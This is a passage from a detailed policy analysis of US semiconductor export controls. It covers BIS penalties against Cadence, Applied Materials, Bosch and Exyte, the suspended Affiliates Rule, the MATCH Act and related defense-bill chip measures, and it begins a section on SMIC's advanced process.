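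The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* describes unusually clear warning signs. Cadence's database listed the center at 54 Beiya Road, which didn't exist. The similar address 54 Deya Road was on the university's campus, and one of the technicians who installed equipment there called it a "military based campus". In 2020 a credit manager found almost no public information about the customer, but Cadence later exported another $15.6 million of goods to it.

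BIS didn't have to prove that headquarters knew the truth. Awareness that something is highly probable counts as knowledge, and BIS can infer that awareness from a refusal to look into the facts. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed regards the case as a response to members of Congress who complained in 2024 that BIS wasn't using the full definition of knowledge.

Some Cadence employees had also hidden the facts from the company's compliance staff. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the university's name only in Chinese characters. When Cadence's lawyers discovered the connection in September 2020, they stopped sales to the center. But the company then agreed to transfer the center's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that one employee called "the same customer".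 Cadence didn't disclose the violations voluntarily, and prosecutors gave it only partial credit for cooperating.

The table compares the four penalties. The Cadence figures cover its main exports to the university and BIS's penalty, without the separate criminal penalties.

| Company | Rule tested | Violations | Penalty imposed | Value of goods | BIS penalty | Penalty as a multiple of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
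| Applied Materials | US origin after work abroad | 2020–2022 | February 2026 | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 |
| Exyte | Transfers inside China | 2021–2022 | January 2026 | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 0.5 |
| Bosch | Foreign direct product rule | 2020–2024 | June 2026 | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 0.5 |
| Cadence | Knowledge of an alias | 2015–2021 | July 2025 | $45.3 million | $95.3 million | 2.1 |

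### Slow cases and a small agency

Applied Materials was penalized almost five years after its first completed shipment, and Cadence nearly a decade after its first illegal export. Investigators need time to work through thousands of emails and shipping records, but meanwhile other companies learn little about how BIS interprets a rule. Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company, found that almost every BIS case in the period it reviewed in 2026 involved SMIC. None of the four cases here tests the controls on chipmaking tools that BIS has introduced since October 2022.

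BIS received an extra $44 million for export enforcement and the protection of sensitive technology in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Miller & Chevalier, and started hiring, particularly agents and overseas officers. For 2027 it requested another $215 million to more than double the enforcement team and add specialized engineers. Engineers would help in a case like Bosch's, where someone has to establish which machine made which layer of a sensor and what technology went into that machine.

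Besides its money problems, the agency has had staff turnover and a long government shutdown, which Miller & Chevalier report contributed to slower decisions on licenses. Such delays can also weaken compliance. Applied Materials pushed ahead in Korea partly because it was still waiting for licenses while, as one manager wrote, competitors were "knocking on their door". A quick refusal might have lost the company the sale, but it would have left the company less time to talk itself into a favorable reading of the law.

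BIS also relies on companies to report themselves, as Exyte and Bosch did. Those two paid about half the value of the goods, while Cadence and Applied Materials paid about twice the value. Applied Materials' settlement mentions no voluntary disclosure. Four cases don't prove a fixed discount, but a company might use them to estimate what reporting a violation would cost. If it discovers $100 million in illegal shipments, reporting them might cost $50 million, while staying silent might cost $200 million if BIS finds out. On those numbers alone, staying silent has the lower expected cost if the chance of discovery is below 25 percent. The risk of prosecution makes silence less attractive, especially for a company that keeps shipping after it has discovered the problem.

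### Whether the fines deter

Bosch made more than $11.4 million in profit on its sales to Huawei, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, so its penalty was about three times that profit. A fine of that size should discourage any company that expects to be caught at least a third of the time.

Applied Materials had more to lose by obeying the export controls than by violating them. It estimated that SMIC's implanter business was worth $112 million to $150 million a year in revenue, and that losing SMIC as a customer would cost it more than $1 billion a year. The penalty was only about a quarter of that annual loss, and about 1 percent of the company's 2022 revenue. The legal maximum depends on the value of the illegal shipments, not the value of the customer relationship they protect. A company could therefore rationally risk a fine on a few machines to keep a customer that buys many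 others, particularly if it thinks a foreign competitor would otherwise get the business.

The non-monetary sanctions could matter more than the fine. BIS imposed a three-year ban on Applied Materials' exports but suspended it on condition that the company pays on time and completes two audits. The company earned about 90 percent of its revenue abroad, so an active ban would severely damage it. For the same reason, companies may doubt that BIS would ever enforce one against the country's largest toolmaker. The threat to individual careers is more credible, because BIS said that the compliance employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer worked for the company. But TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their related investigations without taking action.

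The settlement also doesn't require anyone to return the 54 machines. The EAR prohibits companies from servicing an item they know was exported illegally, so Applied Materials presumably needs BIS's permission to repair them. If SMIC can't get the right parts and expertise elsewhere, that restriction could eventually reduce its output.

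## The suspended rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies

On September 29, 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed organizations, to stop listed companies from ordering through unlisted subsidiaries. BIS suspended the rule six weeks later as part of a trade truce with China, and has since extended the suspension to January 10, 2027.

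### Branches, subsidiaries and neighbors

Under the old approach, what mattered was whether a company was "legally distinct" from the listed one. A branch in the same country was not, so the restrictions covered it. A separately incorporated subsidiary could buy freely unless BIS had listed it too. (AI chips were an exception, because of the separate headquarters test.)

Even without the rule, a subsidiary that acts as an agent or shell for its listed parent is probably breaking the law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns of this in its *Entity List FAQs* (2016), which it updated on the day it suspended the rule. But BIS has to discover the arrangement to enforce the law, and a subsidiary that keeps the goods and uses them itself may be acting legally, even though its listed owner profits.

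Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, described a network of chip factories and suppliers that they say Huawei controls. Some were not on the Entity List, including Pengjin High-Tech, which was building a factory across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic chips. Pengjin could import nearly all the Western equipment that PXW could not. Inspectors would have had trouble ruling out that the two shared machines, though their proximity doesn't prove that they did. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network would buy $7.3 billion of foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, more than half of it from American companies.

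In September 2025, BIS also listed two little-known companies, GMC Semiconductor and Jicun, for acquiring American chipmaking equipment for SMIC's Beijing subsidiary, according to TMTPost's *U.S. Adds Two Chinese Firms to Export Control List* (2025).

Listing companies one at a time is slow. BIS has to find each company, win a majority vote on a committee of government departments and publish a rule. By then the owner may have registered another company.

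### The 50 percent test

BIS published the Affiliates Rule in the Federal Register (2025). It applies to any company outside the United States in which listed organizations together hold 50 percent or more, directly or through other companies. BIS also counts shares held by organizations on its Military End-User List and by certain people and companies under Treasury Department sanctions, and it adds up the shares across all three lists.

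If a subsidiary's listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest ones would apply to it, even if they come from the owner with the smaller stake. The special foreign direct product rules would also extend to subsidiaries, so a Taiwanese toolmaker would have to treat a subsidiary of a Footnote 5 factory like the factory itself.

This example uses the percentages from BIS's illustration. Companies A and B are both on the Entity List. A needs a license for everything subject to the EAR, and BIS presumes denial. B needs a license only for items on the Commerce Control List, and BIS reviews its applications case by case. A owns 35 percent of a Singapore holding company and B owns 15 percent. The holding company owns half of a chip factory in Wuxi.

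1. A and B together own 50 percent of the holding company, so the rule covers it.
2. The holding company faces A's restrictions, because they are stricter than B's.
3. At the next level, the holding company counts as if it were listed. It owns half of the factory, so the rule covers the factory too.
4. An American supplier needs a license to sell the factory even an EAR99 valve, and BIS will probably refuse.

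A and B's combined economic share of the factory is only 25 percent, or half of a half. But BIS treats a company at each level as either fully covered or not covered at all, instead of multiplying the percentages down the chain. This can also help a listed owner. The last row of this table comes from *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025), a guide by the law firm Davis Polk.

| Who owns the holding company | Who owns the factory | Listed companies' economic share | Is the factory covered? |
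|---|---|---|---|
| A 35%, B 15% | Holding company 50% | 25% | Yes |
| A 35%, B 15% | Holding company 30%, A 20% | 35% | Yes |
| A 35%, B 14% | Holding company 100% | 49% | No |
| A 49% | Holding company 60%, A 40% | About 69% | Probably not |

In the last case, A owns just under half of the holding company, so the holding company's 60 percent stake doesn't count toward A's total, and A's direct stake of 40 percent isn't enough. The Treasury Department interprets its own ownership rule this way. BIS hasn't explicitly confirmed that it would interpret the rule the same way, but it said it was adopting Treasury's rule.

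### When the seller can't find the owner

If a seller knows that a listed organization owns part of a customer, it has to find out how much. If it can't, it must treat the customer like the listed owner and apply for a license, unless an exception covers the sale. The application has to name the listed owner and explain what research the seller did. A stake below 50 percent doesn't trigger the license requirement, but BIS considers a significant minority stake or shared board members a red flag.

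A seller can be liable even if it didn't know that its customer had a listed owner, though what it knew affects the size of the penalty. Before the rule, a seller could check a customer's name against a free government database. That database doesn't include the affiliates that the rule covers.

The rule restricted more than 20,000 additional companies, according to The Wire China (2025). Yet BIS expected only 245 more license applications a year, or about one for every 80 of those companies. Either most of them buy nothing subject to the EAR, or BIS expected sellers to stop selling to them rather than apply for licenses.

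### China's response and the truce

On October 9, 2025, ten days after the rule took effect, China announced broad controls on rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. Some closely resembled American controls. Foreign-made goods would need a Chinese license if certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. China would also generally refuse licenses to foreign companies on its own control lists and to affiliates at least half owned by those companies. On the same day, it blacklisted TechInsights, the Canadian firm that had found TSMC's die in a Huawei processor. President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

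The Wire China described the Entity List as central to this sudden deterioration in relations. But the Affiliates Rule probably affected the timing of China's regulations more than their content, because China could hardly have written such detailed regulations in ten days.

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. China agreed to suspend its October 9 controls for a year and to buy more American soybeans. The United States lowered a tariff on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points, and both countries suspended special port fees on each other's ships. The United States also agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule.

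The Treasury secretary first announced the suspension in a television interview, followed by the White House, according to ArentFox Schiff. BIS made it official on November 10 with a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Although the deal was with China, the law firm Paul Weiss understood that the suspension would apply to affiliates of listed companies from every country. A Turkish subsidiary of a listed Russian company therefore benefited too, unless other US restrictions covered it.

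The rule was due to take effect again automatically on November 10, 2026. That September, officials met in New York and Washington for an eighth round of trade talks, as the Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reported, and spoke again by video on November 6. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then postponed the date to January 10, 2027.

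China responded by extending its own suspensions by two months. One of them applies to a ban on exports of goods with military uses to 16 American organizations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that the extensions also covered tariffs, port fees and restrictions on 11 other American companies. As of early December, neither government appeared to have announced what would happen after January 10.

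### Whether the rule would stop evasion

The main argument for the rule is that it restricts a listed company's new subsidiaries from the first day, so the company gains nothing by setting them up and BIS doesn't have to discover them or prove that they are fronts. The Treasury Department has long used a 50 percent test for sanctions, so many exporters already have staff and software for tracing ownership.

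The test counts only ownership, so the rule doesn't cover a factory that Huawei controls through contracts or friendly shareholders. An owner can also avoid the rule by registering a new company in a person's name. Kharon reports that seven days after BIS listed the laboratory equipment company Beijing E-Science, its chairman set up another company at the same address. He owned all of it himself, so the listed company had no stake. TrendForce reports that former executives of the Chinese server maker Sugon started a company called Nettrix after BIS listed Sugon in 2019. BIS would still have to list such companies individually.

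BIS could lower the threshold, and it asked for comments on doing so. But at 25 percent, sellers would have to research many more minority shareholders, and the rule would still not cover a company held in an unlisted person's name. McGuire wants BIS to list every affiliate of China's leading chip companies, but he doubts that any list can stay current as their corporate structures change. He favors countrywide controls, which would apply regardless of who owns the buyer.

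Sellers complain that they often can't get the ownership information they need. JD Supra's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* argues that they can't comply without tracing each foreign customer to its ultimate owners. Crowell & Moring note that many affiliates operate in places where this information is hard or impossible to obtain. The comparison with sanctions is also less reassuring than BIS suggests, because many Chinese companies on the Entity List are not under Treasury sanctions, so exporters had less reason to trace their subsidiaries before the rule.

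BIS put the rule into effect immediately, with a temporary license of about 60 days for some sales to allied countries and joint ventures. Two days later a government shutdown began, which stopped most BIS licensing, according to Davis Polk. This timing made compliance harder, because sellers that couldn't establish a customer's ownership had to apply for a license.

The Affiliates Rule put pressure even on Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes basic chips for cars, far from the most advanced kind. The rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia because its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. A day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government took powers over the company, citing serious problems with its management. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, and carmakers began to run short of parts that cost a few cents each. The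 American rule was at most one cause of the dispute.

### Controls as bargaining chips

BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule because of trade talks, not new evidence about evasion. In September 2025 it wrote that protecting national security required the rule or a stricter one. It did not withdraw that judgment in its suspension notices or find that the risk of diversion had fallen. BIS also said in both notices that it had not considered the public comments on the rule.

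That doesn't make it a bad deal. China's rare-earth controls could have stopped production in many countries, and in return for their suspension the United States temporarily gave up a rule that companies could partly avoid if they were determined to. But China learned that threatening American supplies can get an export control lifted, so it has more reason to retaliate the next time BIS closes a gap.

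The suspension also gives listed companies at least 14 months to buy through subsidiaries or cut their stakes in them to 49 percent. Exporters that want to comply must decide whether to keep paying for ownership research they may not need in January.

BIS could use the suspension to list important subsidiaries by name, but the truce seems to have slowed this as well. BIS added nobody to the Entity List in the first half of 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a government committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but that the administration was holding back to avoid friction with Beijing. China's foreign ministry urged Washington to stop "weaponizing" trade and technology, according to the Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

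BIS has added some controls despite the truce. It sent private letters about Hua Hong's plants, and its rule on overseas data centers took effect ten days after it extended the suspension. The administration may be more willing to tighten controls when it doesn't have to publish a long list of Chinese companies.

If an ally such as Japan restricted sales of parts to Chinese toolmakers at Washington's request, its companies would lose business and might face Chinese retaliation, and the United States could still trade away its own restrictions in the next round of talks.

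## The MATCH Act and the chip provisions of the 2027 defense bill

Congress has tried to take some of these decisions away from the administration. On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the final text of the annual defense bill, which includes three export control measures. The MATCH Act would push allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment, the AI Overwatch Act would limit sales of advanced chips to China, and the Chip Security Act would make companies track the chips they export. The House could vote on the bill that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). As of December 9, neither chamber appeared to have voted on it, so none of the three measures was law.

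### The MATCH Act as introduced in April

Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in the House and Senate on April 2, 2026. The name stands for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) puts the head of BIS and the secretary of state in charge, in coordination with the Defense and Energy departments. Within 60 days of enactment, these officials would have to list the equipment and the Chinese facilities to restrict. They would also have to press allied governments to adopt two kinds of control:

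- a countrywide ban on supplying or servicing the listed equipment in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and any other D:5 country that the secretary of state designates;
- a ban on sending the listed facilities anything that US export rules can reach, and on servicing what they already have.

The allies would have 150 days to adopt the controls. If any ally didn't, the United States would have to extend its own jurisdiction to that country's exports. The officials could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the secretaries of defense and energy agreed and an allied government was taking concrete steps to adopt the controls. The act would expire after five years. If it became law on January 1, 2027, the lists would be due by March 2 and the allied controls by May 31, or by August 29 with the full postponement.

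Japan took nine months and the Netherlands eleven to follow the American rule of October 2022, and the bill allows at most eight months for much broader controls. It defines an "allied supplier country" as any country that makes covered equipment and is not a country of concern. Because components count as equipment, the deadline could apply to Germany, Switzerland, Britain and South Korea as well as Japan and the Netherlands.

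### Equipment that China can't match

The bill covers some tools by name, regardless of their precision: all immersion lithography machines that use deep ultraviolet light, tools that etch and fill the vertical wires in high-bandwidth memory, cobalt deposition tools, and cryogenic etching machines, which cool the wafer far below freezing to cut very deep holes. It also covers equipment, materials and software that already need a license for all of China.

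The list would also include everything in 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 unless officials remove it. This would undo the December 2024 loosening of some tool controls.

The officials would then add any other chipmaking machine "or a component therefor" that no country of concern makes in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. This test depends on what Chinese industry can make, not on how advanced the equipment is. China has no lithography machine comparable to ASML's in any class, so even a machine for making 90-nanometer chips could qualify.

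The test also depends on what China could make on the day the act became law. If the test is read literally, an American pump maker couldn't get its product off the list in 2029 by showing that Chinese factories now widely used equally good Chinese pumps. That would avoid yearly arguments about Chinese progress, but it could leave in place controls whose only effect is to reduce American companies' sales.

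### Chinese factories and toolmakers

A facility would be covered if it made advanced-node chips in a country of concern. It would also be covered, whatever it made, if it belonged to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or any toolmaker headquartered in a country of concern. AMEC, which BIS left off its December 2024 list, would therefore face the same restrictions as Naura.

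The bill covers any facility that such a company has "ever" owned or controlled, so SMIC couldn't free a factory from the restrictions by selling it to a friendly investor, which a listed company could do under the suspended Affiliates Rule.

The bill would exempt factories that exist when it becomes law and remain foreign-owned, including Samsung's in Xi'an, but not any that Samsung builds later. It doesn't specify how much an exempt factory could expand, and it wouldn't stop BIS from imposing stricter limits, as BIS has done at SK Hynix's plant in Dalian.

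The definition also covers facilities anywhere in the world owned by a company that has a joint research agreement with a Chinese toolmaker, which looks like a drafting mistake. As written, it would cover SK Hynix's factories in South Korea if SK Hynix had such an agreement with Naura.

The servicing ban could affect Chinese production sooner than the sales ban, since it would apply to machines that China already owns. The bill defines servicing to include repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on adjusting a process. Under that definition, an engineer in the Netherlands who answered a SMIC technician's question about a machine by phone would be servicing it.

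### A Japanese generator

Suppose a Japanese company makes a radio-frequency generator for etching machines. The generator contains several chips, and controlled US parts account for 5 percent of its value. The company can now sell it to any buyer in China without a US license, even a toolmaker on the Entity List. Under the April bill:

1. The generator would be an "applicable item", meaning one that US rules can reach, because it contains any controlled US content at all. Its chips would be enough on their own, since the bill presumes that US technology or equipment helped make them.
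2. The officials would decide whether Chinese companies make comparable generators in volume. If not, the generator would go on the list as a component.
3. Japan would have 150 days to ban sales of the listed generator throughout China, and of any such generator to covered facilities.
4. If Japan didn't, the United States would have to claim jurisdiction over the generator and impose the ban itself.

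The table shows whether the Japanese company could still sell the generator once the controls were in force.

| Buyer in China | Generator on the list | Generator not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Any Chinese toolmaker | No | No |
| SMIC factory making older chips | No | No |
| Unconnected factory making older chips | No | Yes |
| Solar-panel maker | No | Yes |
| Samsung's existing factory in Xi'an | Yes | Yes |

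The provision in the first row would close the gap in subsystems. A Chinese toolmaker couldn't buy the generator even if the officials decided China already made good ones, because the bill would restrict nearly everything going to toolmakers. The bill would also stop an American supplier from selling a toolmaker an EAR99 valve. A ceramic part made in Japan without chips, US parts or US technology might still escape the restrictions.

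The bill also lets the officials reach foreign machines by restricting what foreign companies do with American components. For example, the United States could forbid ASML to put lasers from Cymer, its San Diego subsidiary, in any machine bound for China, without having to claim that a machine assembled in the Netherlands was subject to US law. ASML could look for another supplier, but the main alternative is Gigaphoton in Japan, which the bill would put under similar pressure.

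### The case for equal rules

Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argue in *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) that chips are a short-lived form of leverage. They wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so even successful smuggling gives China only a temporary supply. Limits on manufacturing equipment have a much longer-lasting effect on what China can make. But allied companies can still sell China older lithography machines capable of making AI chips, and they still service the machines already there.

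Egan and Nie see this as a coordination problem. Each allied government may want tighter controls, but none wants to be the first to give up sales to China. With a common deadline backed by a threat, no government would have to go first. They also respond to the argument that controls push China to build its own tools by noting that sales and servicing help it do so too, because Chinese engineers learn from the machines and the people who maintain them.

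American toolmakers have good reason to want equal rules, since ASML and Tokyo Electron can supply Chinese customers that they can't. But the bill would also end many of the American companies' remaining sales to China, and the rules might not be equal at first. The bill requires regulations on American equipment within 150 days, but sets no separate date for the regulations on countries that miss the deadline. If BIS took another six months to write those, American companies would be shut out of sales that their Japanese competitors could still make.

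### The Dutch objections

The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). It also called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the restrictions "extremely unwise" and sought support from France.

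The Netherlands already restricts ASML's sales to China, but it wants to decide for itself which licenses to grant. The MATCH Act would leave it little to decide, because only a policy of refusing licenses would satisfy the bill. If the Netherlands approved the sale of one immersion machine to a Chinese factory that made car chips, it could lose control over the whole category.

Europeans have resisted this kind of American jurisdiction before. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver anyway, and Reagan lifted the restrictions within five months. ASML depends much more on American parts than those companies did, which makes open defiance less likely.

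China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). An estimate in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk, which would be nearly all of the company's Chinese business.

Members of the Dutch parliament made a broader argument in a letter to Congress, warning that the United States could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). This could happen, for example, if European and Japanese toolmakers start designing machines without American parts because a single one brings a machine under US law. That would take years for a lithography machine but perhaps less for a pump.

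The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. Supporters of the bill could reply that the United States has consulted its allies since 2018 and the rules still don't match. But the allies can object that Washington is asking their toolmakers to give up Chinese revenue while American companies may sell China some advanced AI chips, including the H200. Egan and Nie, who support the bill, concede this disparity and recommend tightening the controls on chips as well.

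### How the defense bill changed the MATCH Act

Congress has attached smaller measures to the defense bill because it passes one nearly every year, which gives them a better chance than they would have alone. In July, Beijing denounced the plan to add the three chip measures (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That month the House passed an earlier version of the bill by 216 to 212. Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, according to Lee (2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

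On the evening of December 8, the MATCH Act appeared in the final text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which runs to more than 4,000 pages. Earlier that day, it had looked as though the act might have to wait. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat who expects Congress to keep restricting exports of advanced chip technology, had said the MATCH Act was too broad and needed changes, IO+ reported. The Dutch trade minister was on his way to Washington to lobby against it.

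Chris McGuire, who had testified about subsystems the year before, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the new version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several important advanced tools that companies can now sell to China. His description suggests that Congress kept restrictions on foreign toolmakers but shortened the list of equipment. It leaves open whether the component clauses, the servicing ban, the restrictions on every Chinese toolmaker and the 150-day deadline survived.

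The component clauses matter most for the gap that the AI Action Plan identified. If the final version covers only complete machines, the Netherlands might have to stop more sales of immersion machines, but the Japanese company could keep selling its generator to Naura.

The chip measures gained support after Jensen Huang testified to Congress in early December about Nvidia's sales and his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved all three measures shortly before he led the hearing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). His committee oversees export controls, so his approval allowed lawmakers to include the measures in the defense bill.

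### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, down from two years in the version a House committee approved in January. The Commerce Department would have to refuse every license for the most advanced chips, according to *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that quotes the defense bill.

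BIS doesn't license Blackwell sales to China now, so the ban wouldn't immediately affect shipments, but it would prevent a policy change like the one on the H200. President Trump suggested in August 2025 that he might let Nvidia sell China a weakened Blackwell chip. The ban would end in mid-2028, however, if it began in January 2027 and Congress didn't extend it. By then, the first Blackwell chips will be more than three years old.

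The defense bill would also limit shipments of certain chips to China and Macau to 50 percent of the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. BIS already applies this limit to the H200 and similar chips, but writing it into law would stop BIS from raising it. The limit could also become stricter in practice as chips age. Once American customers stop buying the H200 in favor of newer models, the US total stops growing, so the volume allowed to China and Macau does too.

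January's version would also have given Congress 30 days to review proposed sales of less advanced chips and the power to block them by joint resolution. Congress has a similar power over arms sales but has never stopped one that way, because the president can veto the resolution and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Reviews would still force the administration to disclose sales in time for members to object, months earlier than the H200 figures came out.

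According to McGuire, the defense bill would also make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips. BIS did much of this in its November rule on overseas data centers. A law would prevent the department from dropping the requirement on its own, and might settle some doubts about BIS's authority to impose it.

### How a chip could prove where it is

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. As introduced in May 2025, it would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require that every controlled AI chip have a way to verify its location before it is exported. Exporters would also have had to tell BIS if they learned that someone had moved a chip to an unauthorized place or tampered with it. Shepardson and Freifeld say only that the version in the defense bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips.

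Most proposals locate a chip by measuring how long it takes to answer a message, rather than by satellite positioning, which works badly inside a data center and relies on a signal that a smuggler can fake. The manufacturer stores a secret cryptographic key in each chip. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature proves which chip answered. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

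Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the answer arrives 2 milliseconds after the server sent the number, the signal traveled at most 600 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometers of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because signals in optical fiber travel about a third slower and network equipment adds delay.

For a data center in Johor, one server in Singapore would be enough to show that its chips aren't in China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there couldn't answer in less than 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up. Ruling out China is harder near its border. If a chip in Hanoi takes 3 milliseconds to answer a local server, the delay would show only that the chip is within 450 kilometers, and the Chinese city of Nanning is about 320 kilometers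 away. More servers and faster connections would narrow the area.

This would make some alleged smuggling methods harder. The alleged replica servers in the Megaspeed case, for example, couldn't have produced the original chips' signatures. BIS could also check thousands of chips without sending anyone abroad, which would help because it has so few overseas officers.

Smugglers could extract a chip's key and put it in a small device in Johor that would answer the server for a chip in Shenzhen. They would have to do this for every chip, and good hardware security could make it expensive. It would be much easier to disconnect the chips from the internet. The server would then get no answer, but this wouldn't prove smuggling, because an honest bank or government might also keep its chips offline. Someone would still have to visit to check, and a disconnected chip in China would keep working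 unless the manufacturer could also disable it remotely.

Nvidia objects to remote disabling. In August 2025 its chief security officer argued that kill switches and backdoors in chips would be a gift to hackers. A flaw in a kill switch could let an attacker shut down data centers all over the world. But a location check doesn't need a kill switch, because the chip only has to answer a message. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that can estimate a chip's location from communication delays.

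The more persuasive commercial objection is that foreign customers may not trust the distinction. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited American proposals to put tracking in exported chips. Buyers in friendly countries might also dislike having their chips respond to a server that the US government can consult. Congress could reduce the problem by publishing the design and allowing the check to record only the chip's identity and response time.

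A six-month deadline would also be hard to meet with new hardware, because chip designers plan years ahead. It would favor methods that work through software on existing chips, which would probably be easier to defeat than a check designed into the chip. The requirement would have little effect on chips already abroad unless their owners installed an update.

### Leaving the decisions with the Commerce Department

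Opponents of the three measures can argue that the administration needs room to adjust. BIS can change a rule when a company finds a way around it, while Congress may need years to amend a law. BIS also sees intelligence and license applications that most members of Congress never see. Under the April version of the MATCH Act, BIS would have 60 days to compare China's whole equipment industry with the world's best, down to the components, while short of staff.

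The administration also uses the controls in trade talks, and it couldn't have offered China a suspension of the Affiliates Rule if Congress had written that rule into law. It has acted before to protect its freedom to change the controls. The Business Times reported that in 2025 the White House backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove the Gain AI Act from that year's defense bill. The act would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips.

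Many supporters want these laws because the administration has been willing to bargain. They can point to the H200 approvals and the lack of visible action on subsystems. Legal limits might also help with allies. Egan and Nie write that allies hear one message from an administration that seems open to business with China and another from Congress, so the controls look negotiable. The Dutch government would find it easier to justify a loss for ASML if it knew the United States couldn't reverse its policy after the next summit.

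Even the April version would leave a reluctant administration some room to limit or delay the controls. Officials could decide that a Chinese generator was comparable to an American one and leave both off the list, or take a long time to write the rules for allies that missed the deadline. The bill would also carry over the Export Control Reform Act's exemption from the usual requirements for public comment and court review, so a competitor that lost sales because of a delay would have trouble suing BIS to make it act faster.

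## What the controls have done to Chinese chip and tool production

China makes many more AI chips than it did in 2022, but its factories still rely heavily on imported machines. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Supporters of the controls see this gap as proof that they work. Critics, including Jensen Huang, say the controls have given Chinese suppliers a protected market.

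### SMIC's most advanced process

SMIC uses N+3, its most advanced process, to make the Kirin 9030, the processor in a flagship Huawei phone. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (TechInsights, 2025), based on a teardown of the chip, describes N+3 as a denser version of SMIC's 7-nanometer technology. In a teardown for SemiAnalysis, the STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) found that the chip's closest metal lines repeat every 32.5 nanometers, about 10 percent tighter than on Intel's 18A process, but they warned that this comparison is cherry-picked. *从麒麟9030看中国半导体的“非EUV生存法则”* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the teardown, explains that Intel deliberately spaced its lines further apart because it supplies power from the back of the chip.

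Transistor density is a better guide. N+3 has about 113 million transistors per square millimeter, slightly more than TSMC's N6 process, which dates from 2020. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips, has about 224 million.

SMIC can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so for the finest layers it prints one set of lines and uses repeated deposition and etching to turn each line into four. The resulting chips are less efficient. According to 虎嗅网, one of Apple's low-power processor cores is 20 percent faster at integer arithmetic than the largest core in Huawei's Kirin, a phone chip made by SMIC, and uses 1 watt while the Kirin core uses 4.5. The Kirin's graphics performance improved by 70 percent over the previous generation but is still far behind that of the best phone chips.

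虎嗅网 also reports that SMIC has licensed its N+3 process and the predecessor to Hua Hong. If so, the US government has to watch a second company's factories, which may be one reason it told toolmakers in April to stop some shipments to Hua Hong.

### Yields and wafer capacity

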